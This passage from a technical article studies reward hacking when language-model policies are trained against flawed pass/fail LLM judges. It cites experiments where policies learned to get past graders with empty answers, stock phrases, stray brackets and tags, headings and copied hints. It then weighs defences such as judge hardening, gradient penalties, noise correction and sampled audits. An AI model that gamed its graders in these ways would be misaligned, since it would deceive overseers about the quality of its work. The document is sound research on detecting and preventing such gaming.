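Bidding just above the cutoff is also risky for a policy whose bids vary. A training step that moves most bids slightly below 5 removes nearly all the reward, and so removes the signal that would raise the bids again. Kumar and colleagues started their policies at a mean bid of 10. In several settings, bidding improved for a while and then collapsed to almost no reward. When they limited the size of each training step and used a smoother function to produce the bids, policies trained with REINFORCE mostly kept a reward of around 20 out of a possible 25. Each episode had five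 auctions, so if a policy won all of them, a reward of 20 would mean an average bid of about 6. That is close to the cutoff but clearly above it, as the model predicts when extra points have a downside.

In the safety-judge experiment by Lee and colleagues, the harmful answers that became more common were far past the cutoff, so a developer who inspected only borderline passes would have missed them all.

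This doesn't exclude a second group of harmful answers just past the cutoff. Late in the two pass/fail runs, Jev gave most harmful answers a 7% or higher probability of harm, but Lee and colleagues do not separate those below 50%, which passed, from those above it, which failed. Jev may give too few intermediate ratings for a pile-up anyway, since it rated only 19.4% of a set of human-labelled answers between 7% and 93%. Jev rated every answer to a harmful request during training, so a histogram of those ratings should be easy to produce from the records and would settle the question.

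Length limits are another place to look, because length is easy to measure exactly. *ThinkPrune* (2025) describes a training method that cuts off each output at a fixed number of tokens (words and word fragments) before grading it. An output that hasn't reached its answer by then gets no reward. Finishing early brings no bonus, so the limit is a true cutoff. The margin model therefore predicts that if a policy's output lengths vary, their average should be well below the limit.

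Two related results don't show that a pass/fail reward makes outputs pile up just over a cutoff. In *LACONIC* (2026), the average length of a policy's answers quickly fell below a chosen budget of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and then stayed near it. But the method controls the average, and answers of 500 and 1,500 tokens also average 1,000. In *REFA* (2024), histograms show lengths clustering more tightly around a target as the researchers strengthened a penalty. That penalty was based on a target length, not a pass mark, so the result shows that training can narrow a distribution when the reward directly encourages it, whereas a pass/fail reward does so only indirectly.

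### How to measure a pile-up

Economists have a standard test for this called bunching analysis. For example, when a tax rises sharply at some level of income, they use it to check whether people adjust their reported incomes to stay below that level. The researcher plots a histogram of reported incomes, leaves out the bars near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many people would have been in the omitted bars without the threshold. An excess over that estimate on one side of the threshold, with a matching shortfall on the other, suggests that people moved across.

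*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to finish high school. Teachers used to grade the exams at their students' own schools. Too few scores fell just below the pass marks, and too many fell at or just above them. The researchers estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. The pattern disappeared after the state changed how schools graded the exams.

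The same test would work for the vaccine judge. The developer would save the scores before applying the cutoff and plot them in narrow bins. Suppose the smooth curve predicts that 180 of 2,000 outputs will score between 7 and 7.5. Chance would move that count by about 13 either way, so an excess of 40 would be fairly convincing evidence of a pile-up.

Many judges give whole-number scores, which pile up at 7 whatever the cutoff is, so the developer should average several gradings of each output. Training a second policy with a cutoff of 8 would show whether the pile-up moves with the cutoff. The developer should also compare the whole histogram with one from before training, since removing failures leaves a sharp drop just below 7 even if no answer's score has changed.

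A cluster of scores just over the cutoff would show that the policy had adapted to the cutoff, but not that it had used the judge's bias to do so. To test for that, the developer needs the true rewards of some outputs from before and after training that the judge scored the same. If answers that score between 7 and 7.5 are worse after training, the judge's bias accounts for more of their score than it did before.

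## What reduces exploitation when a cutoff does not?

An obvious remedy is to raise the cutoff. In the earlier bell-curve example with equally variable quality and bias, half of the average passing score is bias. The mean bias among passes at a cutoff of *t* is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\varphi(t/\sqrt2)}{1-\Phi(t/\sqrt2)}$$

Mean quality is the same:

| Cutoff | Pass rate before training | Mean quality and mean bias of passes, each | Passes that would fail without their bias | Groups of eight with a learning signal |
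|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 25% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 82% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 2.21 | 99% | 2% |

A stricter cutoff selects for better answers, but it selects for more biased ones just as much. It also makes passes so rare that most groups provide no signal.

Raising the cutoff works better against a feature that adds a fixed number of points. Suppose the developer considers a vaccine explanation bad if its true quality is below 7, and the judge's only error is a one-point bonus for headings. Bad explanations score below 8 even with headings, so a cutoff of 8 rejects them all. In general, if the bias never exceeds *b*, a cutoff of *q* + *b* passes only outputs with a quality of at least *q*.

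But an explanation with a quality of 7.4 now needs headings to pass, so the policy still has a reason to add them. The method also works only if the bias is limited, because no cutoff on the judge's scale will reject a stock phrase that the judge gives full marks.

### Training the judge on its mistakes

Hardening a judge means fine-tuning it on outputs that fooled it, labeled with the correct verdict. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) hardened a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge that compares an answer with a reference solution and returns yes or no. They searched automatically for short texts that the judge wrongly accepted as answers. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. The wrong answers included the texts they had found.

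An experiment tested the result by training a policy with half a billion parameters against the original judge and the hardened one, with ten runs per judge on each of two sets of math problems. A run produced 8,000 outputs and counted as collapsed if at least 200 were false positives.

| Problems | Judge | Mean false positives | Median | Collapsed runs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
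| MATH | Original | 655 | 168 | 5 of 10 | 15.4% |
| MATH | Hardened | 42 | 40 | 0 of 10 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K (easier) | Original | 665 | 86 | 3 of 10 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K (easier) | Hardened | 27 | 17 | 0 of 10 | 12.8% |

A few extreme runs, including one with 5,629 false positives, inflate the means for the original judge, but the medians still fell by 76% and 80%.

The original judge's main weakness was accepting empty answers. Hardening cut the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74 across both sets, although Li and colleagues report that the fine-tuning examples did not cover this flaw.

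The hardened judges still had flaws, as Gupta and Joshi emphasize. A new search found 3,954 further texts. At least one of them worked on between 8.75% and 31% of problems, depending on the judge, and on about 10% for the judge used in the training runs. These percentages overstate the immediate danger because a policy can't try thousands of texts on every problem. A single text that worked on many problems would be more worrying, but we can't tell from these percentages whether one exists.

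Li and colleagues also tried a different kind of judge, a specialized one that writes out its reasoning, but all five policies trained against it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, this judge often supplied one in its reasoning and then accepted the solution.

Improving a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't necessarily harden it against exploitation. Huang and colleagues' checker became more accurate after fine-tuning, but a policy still exploited it. A developer who can't fix every flaw could start with the ones with the highest exposure, since exposure predicted which flaw policies found first.

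### Does a stronger judge help?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen policies on school mathematics against judges that did not see the correct answers. The reward was graded, based on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no", and there was no KL penalty. Wang used a cutoff only to count false positives, and set it so that each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The smaller policy, with half a billion parameters, solved 33% of new problems before training. Its results were:

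| Judge | Chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | New problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
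| OLMo 2, 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Size mattered less across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did about as badly as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

The strongest judge prevented damage but improved the policy only a little. Across all 12 policy-judge pairings, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, as a control, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the judges may not have caused its lack of progress.

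Most of the wrong answers that passed were fluent solutions with a mistake. One solution worked out every number correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A judge hardened against stock phrases would probably still miss this error, because catching it requires checking the sum. Wang's cutoff would not catch it either, because the judge scored the answer well above that level. Whether stronger judges reduce exploitation by the same amount under a pass/fail reward remains untested.

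### Penalizing steep rewards

Gradient regularization changes the training and leaves the judge alone. The idea is that an exploit often depends on a narrow set of outputs, such as answers with an odd arrangement of brackets. A small change to the policy's parameters might then lose much of the reward, whereas a policy that writes good answers should keep most of it. The method therefore maximizes

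$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where *J* is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty on steep slopes.

To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same outputs. The difference between the two gradients points in the direction that steepens the slope fastest, so the update moves away from it. In one experiment, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

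*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested the penalty in the experiment described earlier, where a policy learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags. Accuracy on new problems was as follows:

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
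| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Answer key, gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty worked much better than the KL penalty, but it did not make up for the lack of an accurate grader. The judge scored answers on a scale, so the experiment does not show how well the penalty limits exploitation when a flawed judge gives pass/fail rewards.

The paper warns that the penalty could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong. It reports no such case, but a pass/fail reward can easily create one. The gradient of the pass rate contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when every output passes. A policy that always gives an accepted stock phrase therefore has zero gradient, as does a policy that always passes legitimately. The penalty might steer training away from the phrase early on, but it would not move a policy that already gives it every time. The gradient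 also shrinks as the policy converges on the phrase, so a developer watching it for signs of trouble could miss the problem.

The theory behind the method also assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the output, and a cutoff makes it jump.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose correcting the reward for the judge's errors. If the developer knows both error rates, the correction can remove their average effect:

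$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones. A pass then earns 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail earns −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. On average, a good output earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a bad one earns 0.

Standard GRPO would undo this correction, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancel any such rescaling. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving out the division or by dividing by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

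They tested this with real reward models, first converting their scores to pass or fail. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and created wrong answers to half of them. One reward model passed only 2% of wrong answers but failed 39% of correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised a small Llama policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points.

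The correction assumes that every bad output has the same chance of passing. This is false if the policy can trigger the judge's errors, as in the medical example. At the start, the judge passes 5.2% of all wrong answers and fails 5% of sound ones, so a corrected pass earns 1.06 and a corrected fail earns −0.06. Wrong answers earn zero on average, as intended, but those with headings pass 60% of the time and earn an average of 0.61, slightly more than before the correction. Wrong plain answers earn an average of −0.04, which offsets this.

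Better estimates of the two rates would not solve this, because the correction applies the same formula to every verdict. As long as the judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones, the correction doesn't change which types of answer earn more reward than others. Without GRPO's division, it multiplies every advantage by 1/J. That can help when random errors have weakened the signal relative to a KL penalty, but it also strengthens the incentive to use an exploit.

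Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against false positives that a policy can learn to produce. They also describe an experiment in which the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. In that experiment, a related correction failed even when given the true error rates.

### Training against confirmed false positives

A developer can also use trusted labels to identify particular false positives and make them less likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) check some of the outputs that passed and add a correction that lowers the probability of the confirmed false positives. They first remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the pass rate rises. If the judge never fails a correct output, any probability the correction takes from false positives must therefore go to correct outputs.

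One test of the method used a small Qwen model that had to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failing answers. Ordinary GRPO then produced a policy that passed 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. With the correction, the policy was correct 97.2% of the time with checks on every passing answer, and 95.2% with checks on a quarter of them.

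This is a toy task with a single exploit. The formal guarantee holds only if the checks cover every false positive the policy produces. A quarter of all passes is also far more than people could review in most training runs. Still, the method reduced the exploit, while Egashira and colleagues' policies mostly kept their trigger words when a trusted checker graded some training steps.

### What to measure during training

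Detecting false positives requires knowledge beyond the record of passes and fails. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two training runs with the same prompts, judge and starting policy. In one, every accepted output is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Correctness affects training only through the judge's verdicts, so both runs produce the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm based on those records would go off equally often in both.

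An engineer who found thousands of accepted empty answers would notice the problem only because they already knew that an empty answer is wrong. A penalty based only on the policy and the verdicts does not include that information, so it cannot guarantee fewer false positives without also reducing correct outputs.

The developer therefore needs a true reward for at least a sample of outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends tracking the gap between the average reward and the share of correct outputs, along with the share of wrong outputs that pass. In the medical example, these measures behave quite differently:

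| Training time | Pass rate | Sound answers | Gap | False positives among all outputs | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2% | 10.0% | +4.2 points | 4.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 58.9% | +3.9 points | 6.8% | 17% |
| 6 | 90.3% | 91.5% | −1.2 points | 3.4% | 40% |

Between times 0 and 3, false positives become more common but the gap narrows, because the policy produces more sound answers and the judge fails more of them. By time 6, the judge passes 40% of wrong answers, although false positives are rarer than at the start. Most of the remaining wrong answers are the kind it tends to accept. No single column is enough, so the developer should count false positives and false negatives separately.

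The outputs for these checks should come from the current policy. Gupta and Joshi found that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study they describe, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

The checks don't need to be very large. If 10% of passes are false positives, checking 200 random passes estimates that share to within about four percentage points. The same sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one example of a flaw that occurs in 1% of passes.

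Accuracy on training outputs can mislead even when the answer key is perfect. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang's smaller policy was 13 points more accurate on new problems when it sampled its answers, but its accuracy had barely changed when it always chose the most likely next word. Training had made the policy more consistent without detectably improving its best answers, so the developer should measure accuracy both ways.

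A second judge is an easier check to run. Wang had a Llama judge grade the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. The Llama judge accepted about half of the wrong answers that the policies gave before any training. It accepted exploits learned against the weakest Qwen judge at about that rate or less often, and those learned against the two stronger judges somewhat more often. Disagreement between judges can still show which outputs to check first, but both judges may accept a wrong answer.

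Finally, the developer should save the raw score behind every verdict, along with the output and the judge's version. If the judge answers yes or no, the probability of a yes can serve as the score. The developer can then test for a pile-up, see whether scores keep rising after nearly all outputs pass, and calculate what the pass rate would have been with a cutoff of 6 or 8. If the log contains only ones and zeros, the developer has to grade the outputs again to do any of this.
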